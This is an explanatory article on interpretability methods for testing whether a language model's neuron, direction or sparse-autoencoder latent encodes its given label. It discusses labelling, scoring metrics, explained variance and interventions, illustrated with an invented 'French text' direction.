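# Testing what a neural network feature encodes: interventions on its activation and the variance its label explains

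## What a feature explanation claims

Interpretability researchers study what a neural network computes between its input and its output. They often name what a small piece of the network does, for example by saying that a neuron detects curves or that a direction encodes French text. The name, or a sentence that spells it out, is an *explanation* of the piece. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) write in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that safety assessments, bias detection and model editing could all build on such explanations, provided that the explanations are faithful to how the model works. Checking an explanation requires measuring how closely the piece follows the named concept, and changing the piece's value to see how the network's output changes.

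### Neurons, directions and latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, it passes a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and it carries everything that earlier layers pass to later ones.

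Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons. For each token, a neuron reads the residual stream and outputs a single number, its *activation*. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. An activation of 6 therefore moves the stream in the same direction as an activation of 3, but twice as far.

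A *direction* is a vector $d$ of length 1 in the space of a layer's activations. Its activation is the projection $a = \langle h, d\rangle$ of the layer's activation vector $h$ onto $d$, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A single neuron is the special case in which $d$ has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. If $h$ has a large projection onto it, the model represents the input at that layer as strongly involving fur. According to the same paper, the size of the projection should not always be read as the amount of the concept in the input.

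Directions matter because a layer may encode more concepts than it has neurons. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) sets out the usual picture, in which the layer's vector is a weighted sum of fixed feature vectors:

$$h(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present in input $x$. Researchers have to find the vectors $\phi_i$, and one way is to train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to express the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called *latents*, from a large dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

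Researchers took this detour because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but how much they need it is now disputed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The test of a name works the same way for a neuron, a direction or a latent, so it does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Here, *feature* means any of these that someone proposes as one meaningful unit.

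### Where the names come from

Most feature names come from the inputs that activate the feature most. Someone runs a large body of text through the network and sorts the passages by how strongly they activate the feature. A person or a language model then reads the top passages and writes down what they have in common. In the largest effort that Huang and colleagues knew of in 2023, GPT-4 wrote explanations for 300,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. For image models, one method in the survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, collects the images that activate a unit most and picks the word that best matches them from 20,000 common English words.

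We can ask for much more evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave seven kinds of evidence for calling a family of neurons in an image model "curve detectors". They tested the neurons on synthetic curves and rotated natural images. They also read a curve-detecting algorithm off the weights that feed the neurons, examined how the next layer uses their output, and rebuilt the detectors by setting weights by hand. Nobody has done all this for 300,000 neurons, and even for the curve detectors, they left open the possibility that some rare second stimulus also makes the neurons fire.

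### Three claims in one name

"This direction encodes French" can be a weak claim. In the weakest sense of "represents" that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, whether or not the system uses that information. A person's heart rate represents excitement in this sense. Someone who labels a direction "French text" usually means more than that, and the additional meaning can be divided into three claims.

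**The concept sets the activation.** The activation is high on French text because the text is French, and low on everything else. Huang and colleagues describe this as activating on "all and only" the inputs that fit the explanation. Correlation within one sample is too weak to show this, because something that accompanies the concept may be causing the activation. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of a brain response that seems to track the ripeness of apples. If the experimenter uses a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones are not, a response to colour looks the same as a response to ripeness. Similarly, a direction for accented letters would look like a direction for French.

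**Later layers use the activation as that concept.** If the activation changes, the output changes as it would if the text had become more or less French. An activation can follow French perfectly without any later layer responding to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the evidence behind an automatically written explanation shows that the description predicts when the feature activates, but does not confirm any causal role. A feature's effect can also be quite different from what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the token "John", whether the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

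**The activation encodes nothing beyond the label.** The activation still varies among French tokens, but this claim implies that the variation has no meaning. People seldom state the claim, but they rely on it whenever they treat a feature as a switch for one concept and expect no side effects from flipping it.

Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity, and Pohl and colleagues draw similar distinctions. A response is *sensitive* to a concept if one can infer the concept from the response, and *specific* to it if one can infer the response from the concept. It is *invariant* to another property if that property makes no difference once the concept is fixed, and *functional* if later processing uses it. To serve as a sign of excitement, heart rate needs only to be sensitive to it. Pohl and colleagues add that use implies causality, so the strongest evidence of use comes from intervening on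 the response alone.

### Roger's definition

Fabien Roger, in a post written at the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, gives the idea a formal version. Let $N$ be the network, $N_{\le L}$ the part up to and including layer $L$, and $N_{>L}$ the part after it, so that $N(x) = N_{>L}(N_{\le L}(x))$ for every input $x$. A direction $d$ encodes a concept at that point if there are two functions $c$ and $\mathrm{rest}$ such that

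$$N(x) = N_{>L}\big(c(x) + \mathrm{rest}(x)\big)$$

The vector $c(x)$ lies along $d$ and depends only on the properties of $x$ related to the concept. The vector $\mathrm{rest}(x)$ is perpendicular to $d$ and depends on all the other properties of $x$.

Any vector $h$ is the sum of a part along $d$ (equal to $a\,d$) and a perpendicular remainder (equal to $h - a\,d$), so the split itself assumes nothing. The hypothesis restricts what each part may depend on. If the concept for the French direction is only "French or not", $c(x)$ must take one value on all French text and another on all other text. This covers two of the claims, that the concept sets the component along $d$ and that nothing else affects it.

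The definition is stricter than the everyday name in one respect, because it requires the remainder to contain no information about whether the text is French. If a network writes that information into two perpendicular directions and reads it from both, neither direction meets the definition, although "French text" would be a fair name for either.

The equation is weaker in another respect, because $c(x) + \mathrm{rest}(x)$ may differ from the vector the network computed, as long as $N_{>L}$ produces the same output from both. Roger notes this in a footnote, but it matters greatly for leftover variation, because a direction can fluctuate within French text and still satisfy the equation if later layers ignore the fluctuation. It also means that the equation alone does not show that the network uses the concept, since it would hold trivially if later layers ignored French. Showing use requires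 inputs where the concept visibly changes the prediction. Roger's experiments meet this requirement by swapping the component along $d$ between paired sentences. Roger also notes that the swap does not penalize a direction for capturing more than the target concept, so the claim that the activation carries nothing else needs a separate test.

### Why the top of the list is not enough

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that explanations of neurons in BERT, a text model from 2018, changed with the dataset. Shone and Dunlap list this result under the first of three observations that turned researchers away from neurons. Within one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron would share a simple theme, but the top sentences from another dataset would share a different one. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, because the neuron appears to encode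 one simple concept but actually encodes something far more complex. Directions, which are linear combinations of neurons, showed the same effect. It arose partly from the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly because common text corpora cover only narrow slices of the possible English sentences.

A list of top examples does not settle any of the three claims. It shows only that the highest activations in that corpus fall on French. It leaves out French tokens with low activations, so it cannot show that French determines the feature's activation. Reading the list doesn't involve changing the network or examining later layers, so it cannot show whether the network uses the feature. If the feature encodes something else, the evidence may be in mid-range activations or in a kind of text that the corpus lacks.

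Adding a few random examples to the test can still miss an explanation that is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". The usual score for GPT-4's explanations used ten examples per neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Only the random examples could expose the mistake about "2001". If one example in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%. If none does, the explanation can get a perfect score.

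Real explanations also failed when Huang and colleagues sampled 300 that had scored at least 0.8 and wrote test sentences for each. The neurons activated on 64% of the sentences that fitted their explanations, and 50% of the sentences that activated them fitted. A neuron explained as "days of the week" did not activate on a mention of Thursday but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia. Across the 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with their score on the new sentences, so a high original score did not predict which explanations would pass this test.

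Descriptions have improved since. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that a judge model given a neuron's description can distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text contains few near misses, though, and plausible descriptions are easy to produce. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point to work in which standard methods, including SAEs, produced plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights. Those networks were never trained, so their later layers could not have learned to use a concept.

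### A direction labelled "French text"

In an invented example, someone has named a direction "French text". The test data are 10,000 *held-out* tokens, which were not used to find or name the direction, and 20% of them are French. The explanation assigns each token a *label*, "French" or "not French". The average activation for each label, the *class-conditional mean*, is 5.0 for French and 1.0 for the rest. Within each class, the activation has a variance of 1.44, called the *leftover variance*, and a standard deviation of 1.2.

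In version A, the leftover is random noise unrelated to the text. In version B, it is exactly +1.2 for tokens from legal prose and −1.2 for all other tokens. Half the tokens in each class come from legal prose.

| Text | Tokens | Activation, version A | Activation, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, legal | 1,000 | 5.0 plus noise | 6.2 |
| French, other | 1,000 | 5.0 plus noise | 3.8 |
| Not French, legal | 4,000 | 1.0 plus noise | 2.2 |
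| Not French, other | 4,000 | 1.0 plus noise | −0.2 |

The two versions have the same class-conditional means and leftover variance, so no calculation from those figures can distinguish them. Invariance in Pohl and colleagues' sense can, but only if someone thinks to check legal prose. It is 1 in version A, where knowing that a French token is legal does not narrow down the activation, and 0 in version B, where it determines the activation completely.

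Version B also reproduces the BERT illusion on a small scale. On these 10,000 tokens, the thousand highest activations are all on French legal prose, so a reader of the list would label the direction "French legal prose". In a corpus of novels and news, the same direction takes only the values 3.8 and −0.2, so it looks like a perfect detector of French with no leftover variance. In an English-only corpus, the highest activations are on contracts and statutes.

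Neither version shows whether later layers use the direction, for French or for law. If those layers do not use the ±1.2 in version B, legal prose is present in the activation but its presence there has no effect on them, and Roger's equation can still hold. If they do use it, the direction has a second function and the name "French text" is incomplete.

Testing such a name starts with labeling which tokens are French, because every later step depends on those labels. The next step is to compute the explained variance, the share of the activation's variance that lies between the two class means. This requires only running the network and recording activations, and a low value can be enough to reject the name before any intervention. The first intervention replaces each activation with the mean of its class and compares the network's output before and after. If the explanation is a sentence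 with no fixed set of labels, this step uses activations predicted from the sentence instead of class means. The second intervention gives French tokens the mean of the other class to check whether the output changes as the name implies. The last step examines the leftover variance, because versions A and B differ only there.

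## Labelling the test data

Most of the 10,000 tokens in the French example are easy to label, but some are not. The word "restaurant" has the same spelling in French and English. An English article may quote a line of French, and a French article about software may contain code. Whoever labels the tokens should write down a rule for such cases before looking at any activations. Otherwise, they might decide that "restaurant" is French after seeing a high activation on it, which would fit the label to the feature and make the test easier to pass.

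*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) finds that almost all published ways of scoring an explanation compare two lists of numbers, the feature's activation on each input and the probability that the concept is present in that input. Running the network produces the activations. The probabilities take more work, because someone has to choose what form the labels take, who assigns them and which inputs to include.

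### Yes or no, token or passage

A graded label can reflect either uncertainty about whether a concept is present or the degree to which it is present. If seven of ten raters call a token French, a label of 0.7 reflects uncertainty. For a feature named "anger", 0.7 might instead mean fairly angry. The class-conditional mean requires a small number of classes, so a tester who wants degrees of anger has to divide the scale into bands, such as none, mild and strong, and compute a mean for each.

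In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) prefer yes/no labels for SAE latents, which are zero on nearly every token. They argue that a very simple predictor could capture most of a latent's variance by outputting the latent's average non-zero activation where it predicts the latent is active and zero everywhere else.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, tested whether the strength of an activation carries meaning. They sorted each latent's activations into deciles and showed a language model five passages that activated the same latent, four from one decile and one from another. The model had to find the odd one out, which guessing would achieve 20% of the time. It found a very weak activation among four of the strongest in 51% of cases, so strength carries some meaning.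 But it did no better than chance at finding a strong activation among weak ones. If the latents measured the intensity of a concept, both tasks should have been about equally hard, and Paulo and Belrose saw no clear evidence of latents that act purely as scales. The case for yes/no labels is weaker for neurons and directions, which are rarely exactly zero.

The tester can label single tokens or whole passages. Each activation belongs to one token, so token labels match activations directly. Passage labels take less work to produce, but the tester must then summarise many activations as one value, usually by checking whether any token in the passage activates the feature. If the tester instead gives every token the label of its passage, English tokens quoted on a French page will be labelled French.

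### Who assigns the labels

Accurate labels take the least work to get when the source of the data determines them. Official documents published in both French and English give thousands of tokens with known languages and matching subject matter, but they cover only one kind of prose. A tester can get more variety by asking a language model to write French sentences and using the request as the label. However, Oikarinen and colleagues warn that labels made this way are always incomplete, which biases the score towards explanations that are too specific. Generated text can also be too uniform. EleutherAI, the research group that published the first version of Paulo and colleagues' method in July 2024, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A model asked to write sentences for it might use only "don't".

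A *judge model* is a language model that reads the explanation and labels each input. It can work on any text, and its labels agree moderately with people's. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on a four-point scale, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.69 with the two judge-model scores the researchers recommend. Part of the disagreement arose because the people and the model were doing different tasks. When Paulo and Belrose gave both the same task, picking the one passage out of five that did not activate a latent, the correlation across 105 latents was 0.83. The people mostly did better than the model, so the judge was more likely to miss a pattern than to find one that people missed.

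Paid human raters make many mistakes. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether a concept was present in an image. The workers were wrong about 23% of the time. The first version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported a 13% error rate for five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard".

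Errors at this rate do the most harm when the concept is rare. Suppose one such rater, wrong 23% of the time, labels the 10,000 tokens. The rater correctly labels 1,540 of the 2,000 French tokens as French, but also labels 1,840 of the 8,000 other tokens as French. Fewer than half the tokens labelled French are then French. If only 1% of all the tokens were French, about 3% of those labelled French would be. Mixing the classes pulls their means together and lowers the explained variance, even if the direction follows French perfectly.

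### Which inputs to label

The test inputs must be different from those used to write the explanation. Paulo and colleagues show the explaining model 40 activating passages per latent. Any 40 passages have something in common by chance, and an explanation that mentions it will fit those passages better than new ones. Neuroscientists have made the same mistake, and Méloux and colleagues cite work showing that analyses that were not independent of each other produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. Splitting the data by document is safer than splitting it by token, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and an author. Testing on a second corpus is better still, because explanations of BERT's neurons changed with the dataset.

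Holding out data is harder for features that rarely activate. In a sample of 10 million tokens, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of the latents in one large SAE activated at most 200 times, and 15% never activated.

Test data drawn only from top-activating inputs leaves out the rest of the activation range, where explanations written from top examples often fail. One latent in Paulo and colleagues' study responded to "buffer" in the sense of a protective barrier, but also to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. An explanation written from the top examples mentioned only the barrier, and a judge using it classified 74% of passages correctly. With an explanation written from the whole range, the judge classified 93% correctly, an improvement that a test on top examples alone would have missed.

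Random inputs are representative of the corpus, but few of them contain a rare concept. Most SAE latents are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain about one token that activates a given latent, or none.

A tester can solve this problem by sampling inputs from every level of activation. Paulo and colleagues draw ten passages from each decile of a latent's activations and add 100 passages where it is inactive. But the latent is then active in half of the sample, which is far from the true proportion. To estimate anything about the corpus, the tester has to weight each input by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its chance of selection in a uniform sample and $q(x)$ is its chance in the sample actually drawn. If a tester draws equal numbers of French and other tokens from a corpus that is 20% French, each French token gets a weight of 0.4 and each other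 token a weight of 1.6. Explained variance depends on how common each class is, so leaving out the weights would change the result.

**Near misses** are texts that share surface traits with the concept but are not examples of it. For the French direction, they include Catalan and Italian prose, English sentences with words like "café", and English articles about Paris. French chat messages typed without accents test for the opposite error, in which the direction fails to activate on real French. Random text contains few near misses, so a tester has to look for them. EleutherAI tried to find them automatically by taking passages that activate latents with similar directions, but put the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for latents that activate together. Near misses chosen by hand do not reflect how often such text occurs in the corpus, so their results should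 stay separate from the main average.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues use a judge model in two ways, which they call detection and fuzzing. In both, they treat the explanation as a classifier that should separate text where the latent is active from text where it is not.

*Detection* works on whole passages. In the 2024 version, EleutherAI drew five passages from each decile of a latent's activations and 20 random passages where the latent was inactive. The judge read the explanation with five shuffled passages at a time and marked each passage 1 if it fitted the explanation and 0 if it didn't. The score was the judge's accuracy, with active and inactive passages weighted equally.

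*Fuzzing* tests an explanation on individual tokens. EleutherAI drew seven activating passages from each decile. In five of them it marked the tokens that activated the latent, and in the other two it marked randomly chosen tokens that did not. The judge had to say whether every marked token fitted the explanation.

Paulo and colleagues found median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Both scores were 0.51 with a random explanation and about 0.55 for a latent from an untrained SAE, so a score slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

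Detection checks whether an explanation identifies the right kind of passage, but not whether it identifies the right token. Fuzzing can give a high score to an explanation that also fits many passages where the latent is inactive. The explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the marked words were such verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because many passages contain linking verbs that don't activate the latent. Fuzzing can also be too easy. An explanation that described a latent as responding to web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing. A simulator, which has to predict the activation of each token, scored only 0.19 because it could not tell which part of the address was active.

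Neither method tests precision well, because both use random text or random marks as negative examples. EleutherAI found that the judge in the fuzzing test did very badly on the wrongly marked passages, even though random marks should be easy to spot.

Both methods also reduce the activation to active or inactive, which discards the variation within each class. Suppose the French direction counts as active above 3.0. In version B, where legal prose shifts the activation by 1.2, every French token is above the threshold and every other token is below it, so a judge who knows French would get a perfect token-level score. In version A, if the noise is normally distributed, about 5% of tokens fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The direction with a second pattern therefore gets a higher score than the one with only noise.

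### Testing the score with damaged labels

After labelling the inputs, the tester needs a metric for how well the labels match the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such metrics by damaging correct labels in two ways, either of which should lower a sound metric's score. In the *missing-labels test*, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it, as if the explanation were too specific. In the *extra-labels test*, they added the label to random inputs until twice as many had it, as if the explanation were too general.

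They ran the tests on real neurons in vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly. They scaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often it fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric had to fall by more than that for over 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives the results for real neurons.

| Metric | What it measures | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
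|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of active inputs that have the label | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of labelled inputs that are active | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs where label and activity agree | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | How well the labels rank active inputs above inactive ones | 95% | 59% |
| Mean activation difference | Mean activation with the label minus mean without it | 60% | 99% |
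| Correlation, top-and-random sample | Linear fit, with half the sample from the top activations | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | Linear fit between label and activation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | Angle between the two lists | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | 96% | 99% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 94% | 100% |
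| Intersection over union | Inputs both active and labelled, divided by inputs that are either | 94% | 100% |

A tester who checks whether top-activating inputs fit the explanation is measuring recall, which never fell in tests where the explanation became too general. For example, if a neuron responds to cats and dogs, the explanation "animals" has perfect recall, because every image that activates the neuron does show an animal.

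Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 10 tokens out of 10,000 that contain its concept. Removing half the concept labels makes five tokens count as errors, but accuracy drops only from 100% to 99.95% because the 9,990 tokens without the concept still count as correct. The correlation drops from 1 to about 0.71, and doubling the labels instead lowers it by almost the same amount. In the simulations, nearly all the metrics that failed the extra-labels test could still detect the changed labels when the concept appeared in more than 10% of inputs.

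The mean activation difference is the gap between the two class means, which is 4.0 for the French direction. If half the French tokens lose their label, the mean of the labelled tokens stays at about 5.0 and the mean of the rest rises from 1.0 to 1.44, so the gap shrinks by 11%. If only 0.1% of the tokens were French, the same loss of labels would shrink the gap by 0.05%. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that a direction's name is correct when the concept is rare. Explained variance is safer, because with a yes/no label it equals the square of the correlation.

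Sampling can also make a good metric fail. Correlation passed on uniform samples but failed the extra-labels test when half of the sample came from the top 0.2% of activations. Oversampling the top activations makes correlation behave more like recall. Many published scores for language models were computed on samples with this kind of oversampling, including the scores for GPT-4's explanations that Huang and colleagues found unreliable.

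Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories in place of random additions and got essentially the same results. Real explanations don't go wrong at random, so random changes to the labels alone might not be a fair test. They also tried the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how well each metric ranked the correct explanation above wrong ones. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, but it scored 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. They describe passing the two tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

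### How many raters and inputs

These tests start from correct labels, which a study with human raters doesn't have. Labelling all 50,000 images in a standard test set for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600, according to *Beyond Top Activations*. The study reduced this to $2.16 by choosing images more carefully and combining ratings better.

To choose images, it used the fact that some inputs affect the correlation more than others. The best sampling plan picks image $x_i$ with probability

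$$q(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i|$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ are the activation and the label, each with its mean subtracted and divided by its standard deviation. The labels are unknown at this stage, so an image model called SigLIP supplied rough guesses. One fifth of the sampling probability remained uniform, in case the guesses were wrong, and the weights $p(x)/q(x)$ corrected the final estimate. This plan needed about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling.

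The study combined ratings by computing the probability that the concept was present, given the votes, the raters' error rate and how common the concept was. Suppose the error rate is 23% and the concept is present in 5% of images. If two of three raters say yes, a majority vote counts the concept as present, but the probability is only about 15%. Even three yes votes raise it to only 66%. For a concept as common as French in the running example, the probabilities would be 46% and 90%. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for near misses, because three people who can't tell Catalan from French will all make the same mistake.

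The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two image models, with five explanations per neuron. For each explanation, three raters labelled each of 180 images. In validation on neurons with known labels, the correlation estimated from this many ratings was off by an average of about 20% of its true value when SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities, and about 25% when it did not. Using SigLIP without human raters gave an error only about 15% higher than the human study's.

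An error of that size matters less when comparing methods, because much of it averages out over 100 neurons. The study found that even the best method, the only one designed to explain the full range of activations, produced explanations with an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the activations. With a single feature, the error doesn't average out, and a true correlation of 0.5 could easily be measured as 0.4 or 0.6. Testing a single direction therefore requires more labels than this, or labels that come with the data, as they can for French.

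## Measuring how much variance the label explains

If a direction encodes "French or not" and nothing else, a token's label should determine most of its activation. Explained variance measures how much. Let $a$ be the activation and $y$ the label. The law of total variance splits the variance of the activation into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid y]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid y)\big]$$

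The first part is the variance that would remain if every token's activation equaled the mean of its class. The second is the variance within each class, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. The two add up to the total variance because each activation's difference from the overall mean is the sum of two differences, the activation minus its class mean and the class mean minus the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over tokens gives the two parts and a cross term, which is zero because the differences from a class mean average to zero within that class.

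Explained variance is the first part divided by the total:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid y]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

Statisticians call the fraction of the activation's variance that the label explains eta squared, or the correlation ratio. It equals the $R^2$ of a regression that predicts the activation from the label, because each class's mean activation is the prediction with the smallest squared error for that class.

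For the French direction, the overall mean is 0.2 × 5.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.8. The French mean is 3.2 above it and the other mean is 0.8 below it, so the variance between the means is 0.2 × 3.2² + 0.8 × 0.8² = 2.56. Adding the leftover variance of 1.44 gives a total of 4.00, and the label explains 2.56 / 4.00 = 0.64 of it. A direction with the two means swapped would also score 0.64, even though its mean is lower on French, so a tester should report both means along with the share.

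Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, computed this ratio for real neurons and language labels. They looked for neurons in LLaMA3-8B that move its internal representation of a sentence between a region specific to one language and a region shared by all languages. The 100 late-layer neurons that most moved the representation towards Japanese scored 0.40, and the corresponding neurons for Italian scored 0.19. They call a ratio above 0.25 a moderately strong correlation and one above 0.5 a strong correlation. The French direction would count as strong on this scale, but the ratio for the same direction can fall on either side of these cut-offs depending on the sample.

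### Rare concepts explain less

With two classes that have the same leftover variance $\sigma^2$, a gap $\Delta$ between their means and a proportion $p$ of French tokens, the formula becomes

$$\eta^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\Delta^2}{p(1-p)\Delta^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The table applies it to the French direction, with $\Delta = 4.0$ and $\sigma^2 = 1.44$ throughout.

| French tokens in the sample | Variance between the means | Total variance | Explained variance |
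|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1.46 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 1.60 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 2.56 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 5.44 | 0.74 |

The direction responds to French in the same way in every row. When only 1% of tokens are French, nearly all the variance is among the other tokens, and the label cannot explain it. A tester who draws equal numbers of French and other tokens from such a corpus, and forgets to weight them, would report that the label explains 0.74 of the variance instead of 0.10.

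Rarity lowers the explained variance much less when the feature is zero on everything else. For example, an SAE latent might average 5.0 on French with the same leftover variance, but be exactly zero on all other tokens. At 1% French, the variance between the means is 0.25 and the average leftover variance is only 0.014, so the label explains about 0.95 of the variance. A difference in explained variance between a latent and a neuron on a rare concept therefore partly reflects how close to zero each stays on unrelated text.

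Because of this, explained variance means little unless the tester also gives the proportion of tokens that have the concept. The gap divided by the leftover standard deviation is also useful, and is 4.0 / 1.2 = 3.3 in every row of the table.

### Wrong labels lower the score

Flipping a random 10% of the labels in the balanced sample lowers the share of variance the label explains from 0.74 to 0.47. Only 90% of the tokens labelled French are now French, so their mean activation falls from 5.0 to 4.6, while the mean of the others rises from 1.0 to 1.4. The gap shrinks to 3.2 and the variance between the means to 2.56, but the total variance stays at 5.44 because the activations have not changed.

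Random label errors generally multiply the explained variance by $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the correct labels and the ones in use. With balanced classes and an error rate $e$, $\rho$ is $1 - 2e$, so a 10% error rate multiplies the explained variance by 0.8² = 0.64. The loss is larger when the concept is rarer. The same error rate lowers the explained variance from 0.64 to 0.34 when 20% of tokens are French, and from 0.10 to 0.007 when 1% are. At the Mechanical Turk error rate of 23%, using a single rater's labels would lower the French direction's explained variance from 0.64 to 0.13, and someone might wrongly reject the name.

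A second labeller makes it possible to estimate the loss. If two labellers are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, the correlation between their labels equals $\rho^2$. In the balanced sample, this correlation would be 0.64, and dividing 0.47 by 0.64 recovers 0.74. If the labellers share mistakes, such as taking Catalan for French, they agree more often than they would with independent mistakes, and the corrected value is still too low. The formula also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the activation, which may be false if a labeller has seen the activations.

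### Reading a correlation as a share of variance

Many published scores are correlations between the activation and a label or prediction. With a yes/no label, explained variance is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 means the label explains 16% of the variance. The 64% explained for the French direction corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. A typical explanation from the best method in *Beyond Top Activations* has a correlation of about 0.2, so it would explain about 4%.

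Squaring also magnifies measurement error. With that study's average error of about 20%, a true correlation of 0.8 could be measured as 0.64 or 0.96, giving an explained variance of 0.41 or 0.92.

For predictions on a continuous scale, the squared correlation is the share of the variance in the activations that the predictions explain after being rescaled and shifted to fit best. Predictions that are always ten times the activations still correlate perfectly with them, so the squared correlation can overstate how close the two are.

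### When two concepts go together

French text mentions places in France more often than other text does. Suppose someone labels each token by whether its sentence mentions such a place, and this label has a correlation of 0.6 with the French label. In version A, the activation depends only on whether the text is French and on noise. The place label still explains 0.6² × 0.64 = 0.23 of the variance, because it is correlated with the French label. Someone who tested only the place label might conclude that the direction encodes mentions of places in France.

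Entering both labels into one regression explains 0.64 in total, no more than French alone. The regression does not settle how to divide that total, because 0.23 of it is variance that either label could explain. The usual ways to divide it give different answers:

| Method | French | Place in France | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each label alone (marginal) | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| French first, then place (sequential) | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
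| Place first, then French (sequential) | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| What each adds to the other (partial) | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

With sequential sums of squares, each label's share is the variance it explains beyond the labels already in the regression, so the first label's share includes any overlap with later ones. The partial method leaves this overlap out of every label's share. If the correlation between the labels were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the partial share of French would be only 0.06, although French would still be the only thing the direction encodes. Reporting the marginal and partial shares together shows the overlap. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports both for the word vectors that steer an image generator. In one example, all the factors together explain 0.75 of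 the variance.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) choose the order by a fixed rule in *ICON decomposition*. They designed their method, ICON, to find shortcuts in medical image classifiers, such as recognising skin cancer by the ruler in the photograph. ICON needs a layer's activations, labels for a set of concepts, and the outcome the network should predict. It uses partial least squares to find a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the layer's neurons that vary together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

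ICON next uses a sequential regression to divide each pair's variance among the original concepts. The regression starts with the concept that has the largest weight and assigns it all the variance it shares with weaker ones. Adding the results over all pairs gives each concept's share of the layer's variance. Those shares and the unexplained remainder sum to one.

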